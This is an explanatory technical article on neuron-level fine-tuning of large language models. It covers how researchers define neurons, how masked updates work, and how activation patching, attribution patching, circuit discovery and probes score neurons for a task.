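# Finding the neurons responsible for a task in a large language model and training only those

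## What is a task-specific neuron, and what does it mean to train only some weights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Developers adapt a model to a new purpose by training it further, ordinarily letting every weight change. In neuron-level fine-tuning, a localisation method first ranks parts of the network by how much a task depends on them. The developer then trains the highest-ranked parts and holds the rest fixed. Researchers also call this "locate-then-update" or "locating-then-tuning". It rests on the idea that some neurons are specific to a task, but researchers do not agree on what "neuron" and "specific" mean.

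### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which it updates as it runs. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and many of these studies use, has 4,096 numbers in each list. It has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023).

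Attention moves information between tokens. Three matrices turn a token's residual stream into a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first token receives. An output matrix then converts the result back into 4,096 numbers. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own slice of the four matrices.

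The MLP handles each token separately, with three matrices called the gate, up and down projections. Write x for the 4,096 numbers that come in. Each hidden unit of the MLP then computes one number, its activation:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the unit's rows in the gate and up projections, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The unit then adds a × d to the residual stream, where d is its column in the down projection. So g and u determine which inputs activate the unit, and d determines what it then contributes.

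*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) lists the size of every matrix in Llama-2-7B. In each layer, the gate and up projections each turn 4,096 numbers into 11,008, and the down projection turns 11,008 back into 4,096. Each layer therefore has 11,008 hidden units, and the model's 32 layers have 352,256 in total. Each unit has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. The MLPs hold 4.33 billion of the model's 6.74 billion weights, and attention holds 2.15 billion. One per cent of the hidden units have about 43 million weights, or 0.6% of the model.

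### What researchers count as a neuron

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) count about 352,000 hidden units in Llama-2-7B. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) extends the same idea to attention, defining an "attention neuron" as one row of a head's value matrix together with the matching column of its output matrix.

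Other papers define a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix. *Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the abbreviation NeFT for neuron-level fine-tuning, uses rows, so training can change a hidden unit's row in the up projection without changing the unit's other weights. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts rows or columns across the attention and MLP matrices and gets 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. *NeuroAda* (2025) also treats a row as a neuron, but it adapts a few weights in every row. *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation* (2026) uses columns instead. The difference between rows and columns is partly notation, since the same vector is a row or a column depending on whether the author writes the input dimension first or second.

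A third usage treats the entries of the residual stream as neurons. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore lists 4,096 neurons per layer for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, rather than 11,008, the number of hidden units. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) train models to flatter their users less, and they score the entries of the MLP's input. For each chosen entry i, they unfreeze column i of the gate and up projections and row i of the down projection. In PyTorch's usual layout, these weights connect entry i to all the hidden units of the layer. Training therefore updates three weights in every hidden unit for each chosen entry, rather than all the weights of a few units, as it does when the neurons are hidden units.

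*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses the narrowest definition of a neuron, "a single scalar value within a parameter matrix". By that definition, its top 20% of neurons in Mistral-7B are 1.4 billion individual weights.

For most of this work, a neuron can be defined as one unit of a layer together with its row or column of weights. A component is a whole weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one attention head or the up projection of one MLP. A sub-network is any subset of the weights, usually spread over all layers, that a researcher treats as a single trainable group.

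Applied to Llama-2-7B, the four ways of counting give these figures (the second row assumes that the selection spreads evenly over the matrices):

| What counts as one neuron | Neurons in the model | Weights in each | Weights in 1% of them | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit of the MLP | 352,256 | 12,288 | 43 million | 0.6% |
| Output row of any attention or MLP matrix | 1,359,872 | 4,096 or 11,008 | 65 million | 1.0% |
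| Residual-stream entry, with its MLP weights | 131,072 | 33,024 | 43 million | 0.6% |
| Single weight | 6.74 billion | 1 | 67 million | 1.0% |

Even where two rows agree on the number of weights, the weights are different ones. The percentages in the literature also have different denominators. Xu and colleagues report 9% of all parameters, or 614.4 million weights. The same number of weights would make up 50,000 complete hidden units, or 14% of the units. The 90 neurons that Ji and colleagues find in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are 0.0072% of its rows and columns. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) unfreezes every module that contains one of its chosen neurons, so readers can infer very little about the share of weights trained from the share of neurons located. Comparing a method that needs 1% with one that needs 10% requires knowing how many weights each trains and which matrices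 they come from.

### What makes a neuron specific to a task

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) tested whether neurons encode a specific skill, such as telling positive from negative reviews, and not just something general like recognising parts of speech. If they do, similar tasks should involve similar neurons, and disturbing the neurons found with one sentiment task should reduce performance on another sentiment task more than on an unrelated task. The experiments supported both predictions.

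A looser criterion uses activity alone. *SelectInfer* (2026) took ten batches of ten prompts per dataset and marked the 40% most active neurons for each batch. Selections from the same dataset overlapped by 58.6% (questions about everyday physics) to 69.5% (news summaries), while selections from different tasks overlapped by 24–26%. If "overlap" means the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either selection, two random selections of 40% would overlap by about 25%. The overlap between different tasks is then about what chance would produce, while the overlap within a task is well above chance but far from complete.

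A neuron can also be very active during a task without being specific to it. Ji and colleagues looked for neurons that are strongly active on every kind of prompt, which they call keystone neurons. Switching off the 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced its scores on general knowledge, mathematics, multilingual problems and programming to zero. Switching off 90 random neurons only lowered the general-knowledge score from 0.713 to 0.706. Keystone neurons are very active while the model solves an equation, but they are not specific to mathematics, because the other tasks depend on them too. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several unrelated features. A neuron is therefore specific to a task to the degree that the task depends on it more than other tasks do.

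### Ways of training a finished model

In full fine-tuning, a developer continues training a finished model, generally on a smaller and more specialised dataset, and every weight may change. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is high when the model gives the next token of the example answer a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can use either method with all the weights free to change or with most of them frozen. Even when all the weights are free, the two methods may change different amounts of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning then changes only about 5–30%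 of the weights.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual lightweight alternative to full fine-tuning, so experiments on training located neurons usually compare against it. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the adapted layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix and a rank of 8, B and A have 65,536 weights between them, against 16.8 million in W. Although LoRA trains few weights, adding BA generally changes every entry of the matrix the layer uses. Training located neurons leaves most entries untouched and doesn't limit the rank of the change within the selected ones. Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches in one version of their method, which ranks components instead of neurons and gives the more important matrices a higher LoRA rank, between 1 and 32.

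### The masked update

To train only some weights, a developer multiplies the gradient by a mask, a list of zeros and ones that says which weights may change. The gradient holds one number per weight and states how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023) writes the rule as

new weights = old weights − step size × (gradient × mask)

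with the multiplication in the brackets done entry by entry. Take four weights, a step size of 0.1, and a mask that selects the first and the last:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New value, full fine-tuning | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| New value, masked | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

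To train a whole neuron, the developer sets the mask to one for every weight in its row or column. The model still uses the frozen weights in its computation, and they still affect the gradients of the trainable weights.

The optimisers used to train language models can change a weight even when its gradient is zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at every step, separately from the gradient. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains that each step in the PyTorch implementation multiplies a weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate (the step size) and the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the third weight above would shrink from 0.80 to 0.7992 in one step, and to about 0.29 after a thousand, although its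 mask is zero throughout. That learning rate is far too large for a real model. At 0.00001, the same thousand steps would shrink the weight by only 0.01%. AdamW also keeps a running average of past gradients, so if the developer starts masking a weight's gradient halfway through training, the weight keeps changing for a while even without decay.

The leak can be serious in a long training run. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, added 32,000 vocabulary entries for Indian languages to a 30-billion-parameter model and meant to train only the new rows. Weight decay moved the frozen rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. The model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell during this stage from 71.5% to 34.0%, not far above guessing. They fixed the problem by saving the old rows before every step, restoring them immediately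 afterwards, and checking that they matched bit for bit. Excluding frozen weights from the decay would also prevent the leak. O'Brien and colleagues combine a gradient mask with AdamW and weight decay, so their method needs such a precaution.

### What the method is supposed to achieve

Researchers hope that training only selected neurons will have three benefits. The model should learn the target task better, because the updates go where the task is already handled. There should be less forgetting, which is the loss of retained abilities (things the model could do before training and should still do afterwards). The changes should also be open to inspection, since the mask lists every place they happened. O'Brien and colleagues cite all three benefits, and warn that updating every neuron can introduce new failures unrelated to flattery. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports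 the first two benefits in training for one programming language, where its method beat LoRA with fewer updates and much less forgetting. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds reduced computation as a benefit, but a mask alone saves little computation, because the program usually computes the full gradient before it zeroes most of it.

A good score after training only selected neurons is weak evidence that the training worked because those neurons were task-specific. Ji and colleagues trained only their keystone neurons, which every task uses, and report larger gains than full fine-tuning in mathematics and safety, with other abilities better preserved. Updating a small set may thus help for reasons unrelated to task-specificity. A list of several thousand altered neurons also shows only where the model changed, not what the change does.

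Chen and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that the developer has to choose the neurons before training, but the mechanism for a new skill exists only once the model has learned it. If the choice is wrong, the mask freezes weights that the skill depends on. How much this matters depends on whether the important neurons are stable, and researchers use "stable" in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "stable"

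Selection stability means that a method picks the same neurons when the random seed, data sample or set of prompts changes. Ji and colleagues repeated their search with five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets shared 74–97% of their union, depending on the model. Xu and colleagues found overlaps of 61–76% when they changed the dataset, its size or the length of the preliminary training. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* looks for "stably activated" neurons, meaning neurons whose activation varies little from example to example. This criterion doesn't establish whether a second search would choose the same neurons.

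Mechanism stability means that the same neurons matter for the task before and after training. A method could select the same neurons on every run and still lack mechanism stability if training shifts the task to other parts of the network. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits, the networks of components and connections through which a model performs a task, but its terms differ from the ones used here. Its "Circuit Stability" is a form of selection stability, measured as the rank correlation between circuits found with two random fifths of the data. Its "Circuit Distance" corresponds to mechanism stability and adds up how far the causal effect of each connection has moved since training began.

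Sometimes "stable" describes the model's behaviour, and a stable method is one that preserves the model's existing abilities. This is hard to measure because a single benchmark score cannot distinguish a lost ability from a lost habit. After reinforcement learning, the model of Raj and colleagues answered 91.7% of a set of Indian-language reading questions in English, up from 8.7%, because it was not rewarded for answering in the language of the question. Its score on those questions fell, but accuracy roughly doubled among the answers it gave in the right script. Although this subset is self-selected, the pattern suggests that the model had lost the habit of answering in the question's language but not the ability.

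Finally, training itself can be stable, meaning that the loss falls smoothly and the result does not depend heavily on the learning rate. Sensitivity to the learning rate affects any comparison between masks. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) points out that small-magnitude weights typically need a higher learning rate than others, and tunes the rate separately for each selection rule when it compares small weights with those with large gradients. An experiment that uses one learning rate for located neurons, random neurons and full fine-tuning may be measuring which of them that rate suits.

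## How do gradients and causal tests score neurons for a task?

To build a mask, a developer needs a score for each neuron. The most direct way to get one is to change the neuron's activation while the model works on a task and measure how much the output changes. Activation patching does this for one neuron at a time, while attribution patching uses gradients to estimate these effects for all neurons at once.

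### Replacing one activation at a time

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts. On the clean prompt, the model shows the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. The corrupted prompt is very similar but calls for a different answer. For example, the clean prompt could be "The capital of France is" and the corrupted one "The capital of Italy is". The researcher also chooses a metric, which reduces the model's output to one number. A common choice is the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, here "Paris" and "Rome".

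The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but overwrites one neuron's activation with the saved value. The later layers then compute their results using the overwritten value. If the gap between "Paris" and "Rome" falls from 5 to 3, the neuron's original activation accounted for 2 points of the gap. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) averages this effect over many pairs of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique.

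Switching a neuron off, as Ji and colleagues did with their keystone neurons, is the special case in which the replacement value is zero. Taking the value from a corrupted prompt instead makes the test more selective. Neel Nanda's essay *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as a huge number of circuits, some of which are in use on almost any prompt, such as those that detect English text. These circuits do much the same on both prompts, so swapping their activations changes little, and the neurons that distinguish France from Italy get the high scores.

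Patching takes a lot of compute because every neuron needs its own run. Llama-2-7B would need 352,256 runs for one pair of prompts, even if the researcher patched each hidden unit at only one token. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron separately at each token, which gives 2.7 billion candidates for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

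Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a much faster approximation, which he had worked on while at Anthropic. Write M(a) for the metric as a function of one neuron's activation a, with everything else as in the clean run. Activation patching measures the difference between M(a_clean) and M(a_corrupted). For a small change in a, the metric moves approximately along a straight line:

M(a_corrupted) ≈ M(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂M/∂a

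Here ∂M/∂a is the gradient, the slope of the metric at the clean activation. Rearranging gives the attribution score:

M(a_clean) − M(a_corrupted) ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂M/∂a

The left side is the exact drop in the metric when the researcher patches the neuron. The right side is a first-order approximation of that drop, which means it uses the slope of M and ignores the curvature. This gradient is taken with respect to an activation, not a weight as in the masked update.

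One forward pass on the clean prompt gives a_clean for every neuron, and one on the corrupted prompt gives a_corrupted. Because the metric is a single number, one backward pass then gives its gradient with respect to every activation. This pass starts from the metric and works back through the layers, using each layer's gradients to compute those of the layer before. Each neuron's score then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. For a thousand pairs of prompts, scoring the hidden units of Llama-2-7B takes 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes, whereas activation patching would take over 352 million forward passes.

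The same idea works with weights instead of activations. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes the difference between the weights of a base model and those of its fine-tuned version, multiplies it by a gradient, and sums the results for each neuron or attention head. Masks based on Fisher information use squared gradients with respect to the weights. Chen and colleagues extend attribution patching to predict the scores that neurons will have after fine-tuning.

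### When the straight line fails

Suppose that the metric depends on two neurons as follows:

M = 2 × a₁ + 4 × σ(a₂)

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat for large inputs. It represents how the rest of the network responds to the second neuron.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | 1.5 | 6 |
| Corrupted activation | 0.5 | 0 |
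| Gradient at the clean activation | 2 | 0.0099 |
| Attribution score | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| True effect of patching | 2.00 | 1.99 |

The two neurons matter equally, but their attribution scores differ by a factor of more than 30. The first neuron's effect is linear. The second neuron is saturated. Its clean activation of 6 lies on the flat part of the curve, where a small change makes almost no difference, but reducing it to 0 lowers σ from nearly 1 to 0.5. A developer who trained only the top-scoring neurons would freeze the second one.

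Kramár and colleagues find many such misses among the queries and keys of attention heads, because attention weights saturate in the same way. To address this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less compute than two forward passes. They also identify a failure that occurs when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 20%, the estimated total is zero. To catch these cases, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores.

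Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the combined response of all the later layers. Saturation immediately around the neuron explains only some of it. The curvature of the later layers' combined response was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the scores with the local curvature alone produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

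Zhang and Wang instead compute the curvature of the whole downstream network along the direction of the patch, which takes one additional backward pass. Half of this second-order term is the correction to the original estimate. They divide the correction by the estimate to get a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For neuron 2 above, the score is about 3, so the method would flag the estimate as unreliable. Adding the correction raises the estimate only from 0.06 to 0.24, because the curve bends too much for a single step. Splitting the patch into three steps and correcting each one gives 1.80. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

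Another solution is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations. For neuron 2, averaging the gradients at 1, 3 and 5 gives an estimate of 1.99, matching the true effect. Integrated gradients uses this idea, and the computation it needs grows with the number of points. Even a single gradient at the midpoint gives an estimate of 1.08, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that midpoint gradients were also closer to the true effect at most of the places tested inside a network.

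The errors may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four parts of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error it measured, and that the errors leaned consistently in one direction, so a few exact patches could correct many estimates. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter and then patching the highest-ranked neurons exactly. Exact patching removes neurons with inflated scores, but the filter would already have excluded neuron 2. They also patch random groups of the low-ranked neurons to estimate how large an effect the filter could have missed.

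For most individual neurons, a straight line closely approximates how changing the activation affects the model's output. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) moved the activations of randomly chosen neurons up and down in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. They fitted a line to the results and called its slope the neuron empirical gradient. Within two units of the original activation, 92–97% of neurons had a nearly linear effect in six of the seven models, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B. Most randomly chosen neurons have tiny effects, so this is weaker evidence about the few neurons that a task depends on most.

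Measuring an empirical gradient takes about a hundred runs per neuron and prompt, so Zhao and colleagues estimate it from the ordinary gradient. The two agreed closely in size (an average correlation of 0.96) but often differed in sign. To correct this, they multiply the ordinary gradient by the sign of the activation. A derivative should already have the same sign as the local slope, so the mismatch may come from how the experiment measured shifts, for instance if it counted movement away from zero as positive, instead of movement upwards. With the correction, the estimates for Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured gradients, against 0.54 for integrated gradients, and took 0.16 seconds instead of 19.

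### From single prompts to tasks

A neuron's score on one prompt may reflect the prompt's topic or wording, so finding neurons for a task requires combining scores across examples. Song, He and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* Their method, Causal Gradient Variation with Special Tokens, scores neurons only at the tokens that matter most for carrying out the task, because including other tokens would also select neurons that handle ordinary text. They suppressed and amplified the selected neurons on eight public tasks, and the changes in performance suggested that the neurons were specific to those tasks.

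Suppressing a neuron can show that a model uses it, but not that training it is a good way to improve performance on the task. In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2025), Leng and Xiong used gradients on each task's data to locate neurons, then found in deactivation and fine-tuning experiments that these neurons were closely tied to the task. For continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another, they tuned only the current task's neurons.

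These methods look for neurons that support a task. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also look for neurons that hinder it. Their method, NeuronLLM, works on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by luck. They therefore write three versions of each question, with the same four options in different orders, and add up each neuron's scores across them. They count the model as understanding a question only if it gets at least two versions right. Independent random guesses would pass this test 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a single question.

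NeuronLLM's metric is the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. A neuron that raises the scores of all four option letters equally doesn't change this metric, but it could score highly on a metric based on the correct letter alone. The method uses integrated gradients, with 16 points between zero and the neuron's actual activation. It discards neurons that help on one example and hinder on another, then selects the 100 most helpful hidden units and the 100 most harmful, using only five examples per task.

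Li and colleagues tested the selection on four tasks: recognising named entities, finding phrases, classifying sentiment and answering common-sense questions. They silenced helpful neurons and doubled the activations of harmful ones, changing 100 neurons in total. In Llama-2-7B, this lowered accuracy by an average of 51% of its starting value, from 43–60% to 19–28%, which is roughly the level of guessing. The reverse intervention raised accuracy by 17%. When they changed 100 random neurons instead, the first intervention didn't lower accuracy on average, and the reverse raised it by only 0.7%.

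Silencing only the helpful neurons reduced accuracy by 42%, and exciting only the harmful ones reduced it by 45%. These results somewhat favour the combined intervention, because Li and colleagues tried several mixtures of the two groups and reported the best. Still, the large effect of the harmful neurons suggests that training only the helpful ones could freeze some of the weights most worth changing. NeuronLLM doesn't test this, because it silences or doubles neurons rather than training them.

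The method also selected many of the same neurons for more than one task. Changing 100 of these shared neurons lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by an average of 38.5% in Llama-2-7B. Some of them may handle the multiple-choice format that the tasks share. After Li and colleagues removed the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected their own task.

### Direct contribution to one token

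Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, use a score that needs neither a gradient nor a corrupted prompt. Their method, FiNE, is designed for knowledge editing, which replaces a single fact in a model, such as a person's citizenship. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, using one row w per token. A hidden unit with activation a and output vector d therefore makes this direct contribution to a token's score:

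contribution = a × (w · d)

FiNE selects about 20 neurons per fact and learns a change to the output vector of each. For the fact that an actress is a citizen of India, the highest-scoring neuron in Llama-2-7B had an output vector that most favoured the tokens "India" and "Indian". FiNE's scoring formula leaves out what later layers do with a neuron's output, so it can miss neurons that work through other neurons. The neurons it finds are mostly in the higher layers. Pan and colleagues exclude the last few layers because editing those made the model's writing much more repetitive.

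In their tests on Llama-2-7B, editing the located neurons produced the new answer 99.9% of the time, and editing random neurons produced it 98.9% of the time. When the question used another name for the same subject, these figures fell to 89.8% and 73.9%. Random neurons could therefore store the new answer almost as well, but the edit carried over less reliably to other wordings. In GPT-J, an older model, editing random neurons was less successful even on the original question, at 85.6% compared with 99.8% for located neurons.

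FiNE's score suits facts because a fact has a fixed answer. In a skill such as addition, the answer changes with the problem, so summing the contributions across problems would tend to favour neurons that promote digits in general and could miss those that compute the correct digit.

### Scoring the connections

A neuron's score doesn't show which later parts of the network use its output. Circuit discovery addresses this by treating the model as a graph, whose nodes are typically attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and scoring the connections, or edges, between them. Because all nodes share the residual stream, each node has an incoming edge from every node in earlier layers.

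To patch an edge, the researcher gives one later node the corrupted value of an earlier node's output, while all other nodes still receive the clean value. ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, tests edges with a separate forward pass for each measurement. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. They score each edge by multiplying the difference between its corrupted and clean values by the gradient there. They then average the scores over many pairs of prompts and remove the least important edges, and the remaining edges form the circuit. They report that this method recovers circuits better than all earlier automated methods.

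Edge scores have the same weaknesses as neuron scores, and the same fixes help. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a variant with integrated gradients for greater accuracy. Zhang and Wang's correction recovered more of the relevant attention heads in two benchmark circuits.

A developer can't turn a circuit directly into a mask, because an edge is not a set of weights. Its strength depends on how the earlier node writes to the residual stream and how the later node reads from it, so training an edge means training weights at one or both ends that the nodes' other connections also use. If the nodes are whole MLP blocks, the developer still has to choose neurons within them.

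### What the scores can miss

Attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron whose activation is the same on both prompts, so the corrupted prompt largely determines which neurons a researcher finds. If the clean prompt is "The capital of France is", corrupting it to "The capital of Italy is" highlights neurons that identify the country, while "The currency of France is" highlights neurons that identify the question. This is a serious problem for finding the neurons behind a skill, because both prompts may require that skill. For example, if the clean prompt is 34 + 52 and the corrupted one is 34 + 57, a neuron that activates equally for any addition scores zero.

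Replacing activations with zero avoids this problem but creates another, because neurons that every task needs, such as keystone neurons, then get high scores. Zero may also be a value that a neuron rarely takes in normal use. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics and ways of corrupting prompts, and found that these choices could change which parts of a model seemed to matter. As a practical example, Pan and colleagues point to earlier editing methods that located facts with causal tracing, which they think focuses too much on the subject of a fact. When those methods changed one fact about a person, they often changed other facts about the same person too.

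Corrupting one neuron at a time can miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one leaves the answer intact, so both get low scores even though the model fails when both are corrupted. Starting from the corrupted run and restoring one clean activation at a time would find these neurons, but it would miss pairs in which both neurons are necessary, since restoring only one doesn't recover the answer. Testing every pair would catch both cases, but the hidden units of Llama-2-7B form 62 billion pairs.

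Zhao and colleagues found signs of extensive redundancy among neurons. They ranked the neurons of Llama-2-7B by how consistently their gradients indicated the correct answer to a task, then predicted answers by majority vote within groups of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than chance. This shows that the neurons carry information about the answer, but not that the model depends on them. Still, if many sets of neurons can represent a skill, a short list of top scorers may be one of many workable choices.

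Most of these tests also use one-token answers, which keeps the metric simple but ties the scores to particular words. On a paraphrase recognition task, Zhao and colleagues found that 97% of neurons had gradients of opposite sign for "yes" and "no". The neurons they selected still worked when the instructions or the examples in the prompt changed, but much less well when the answer words changed. Some of the apparent skill at recognising paraphrases was therefore specific to those words.

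Fine-tuning data usually consists of longer answers, for which a researcher can use the summed log-probability of all the tokens in a reference answer as the metric. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, however, many of those tokens are ordinary prose, so the scores would not separate neurons used for writing sentences from neurons used for calculating. Song and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring only the most important tokens, but this requires a way to decide which tokens those are.

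## How do probes and activation patterns pick out neurons?

Gradient methods and patching measure how a neuron affects the model's output. Another approach, which takes less compute, is to record activations while the model runs and look for neurons whose activity correlates with the task. It needs no backward pass or corrupted prompts, and it suits behaviours such as flattery, which no single answer token captures. However, it measures only correlation, so a neuron's activity may track the right answer even though the model would give the same answer without that neuron.

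### From predicting the label to doing the work

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays frozen. To find neurons for sentiment, the researcher runs the model on labelled reviews, records the activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and fits the weights of

P(positive) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

where σ is the sigmoid. The neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative, are the candidates. The weights are comparable only if the researcher first rescales the activations. Otherwise, a neuron that varies between 0 and 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one that varies between 0 and 1 to influence the probe equally.

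A probe can score well without finding anything about the task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe may memorise which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and retrain the probe. If it learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that it has found the concept.

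Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring how much performance falls. The equivalent test for a list of neurons is to silence or disturb them and compare the drop in performance with the drop from doing the same to an equal number of random neurons.

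### Skill neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues scored how well each neuron works as a classifier on its own. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 model with about 125 million weights, and adapted it to each task by prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a few vectors, called soft prompt tokens, placed before the input. They then recorded each neuron's activation on those tokens.

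A neuron's baseline is its average activation on a soft prompt token over the training examples. The neuron "predicts" a positive label whenever its activation is above the baseline, and its accuracy is the share of validation examples on which this prediction is right. The score is

predictivity = max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

so a neuron that is right on only 20% of examples scores 80%, because reversing its prediction would be right that often. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues took the best of 127 soft prompt tokens, repeated the prompt tuning five times with different starting values and data orders, and averaged the five scores. Skill neurons are those at the top of the resulting ranking. The averaging favours neurons that predict the label under every prompt, not just one.

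On a set of film reviews, the best single neuron was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. Picking the best of many neurons inflates the score somewhat, but in a randomly initialised model the best neuron reached only 52.8%. The choice of tokens also mattered. Older methods, which took a neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the input, found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

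A neuron could match the model's accuracy because it carries an answer that earlier layers have already worked out. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to the activations of the top neurons, accuracy fell much further than when they added it to random neurons. The model therefore depends on the skill neurons, but they may only pass on the answer rather than compute it. The scores were also not tied to particular answer words, unlike the gradients that Zhao and colleagues measured. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answer words with random ones, the rankings still had an average correlation of 0.87.

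Some scores based on activations fail to find important neurons. Wang and colleagues also ranked neurons by a "selectivity index" from earlier work, but disturbing the top-ranked neurons did no more damage than disturbing random ones. *CRANE* (2026) similarly criticizes research on language-specific neurons for typically treating selective activation as importance.

Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons form during pre-training, before the model is adapted to the task. With random, untrained prompts, the best neuron classified 78.1% of the film reviews correctly, and 83.3% with a prompt written by hand. The evidence is weaker for tweets, where the pre-trained model's best neurons scored about 48% with either kind of prompt, the same as in the randomly initialised model. The neurons also remained important when they adapted RoBERTa in two other ways, by training small added layers or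 only the bias terms. Both methods leave the neurons' own weights frozen, so we can't tell from this test whether the same neurons would still matter after training that changes those weights.

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, replicated the main result in RoBERTa and extended it to T5, which has a different architecture. Setting the top 1–15% of neurons to zero reduced accuracy much more than zeroing random neurons did. They then tested the models on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a model. RoBERTa's accuracy fell below chance, to 37–45%, and almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. This is partly because the predictivity score can't fall below 50%, but the best neurons were more accurate than the model even without the reversal step. Some neurons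 may therefore have encoded the right answer even though the model didn't use it.

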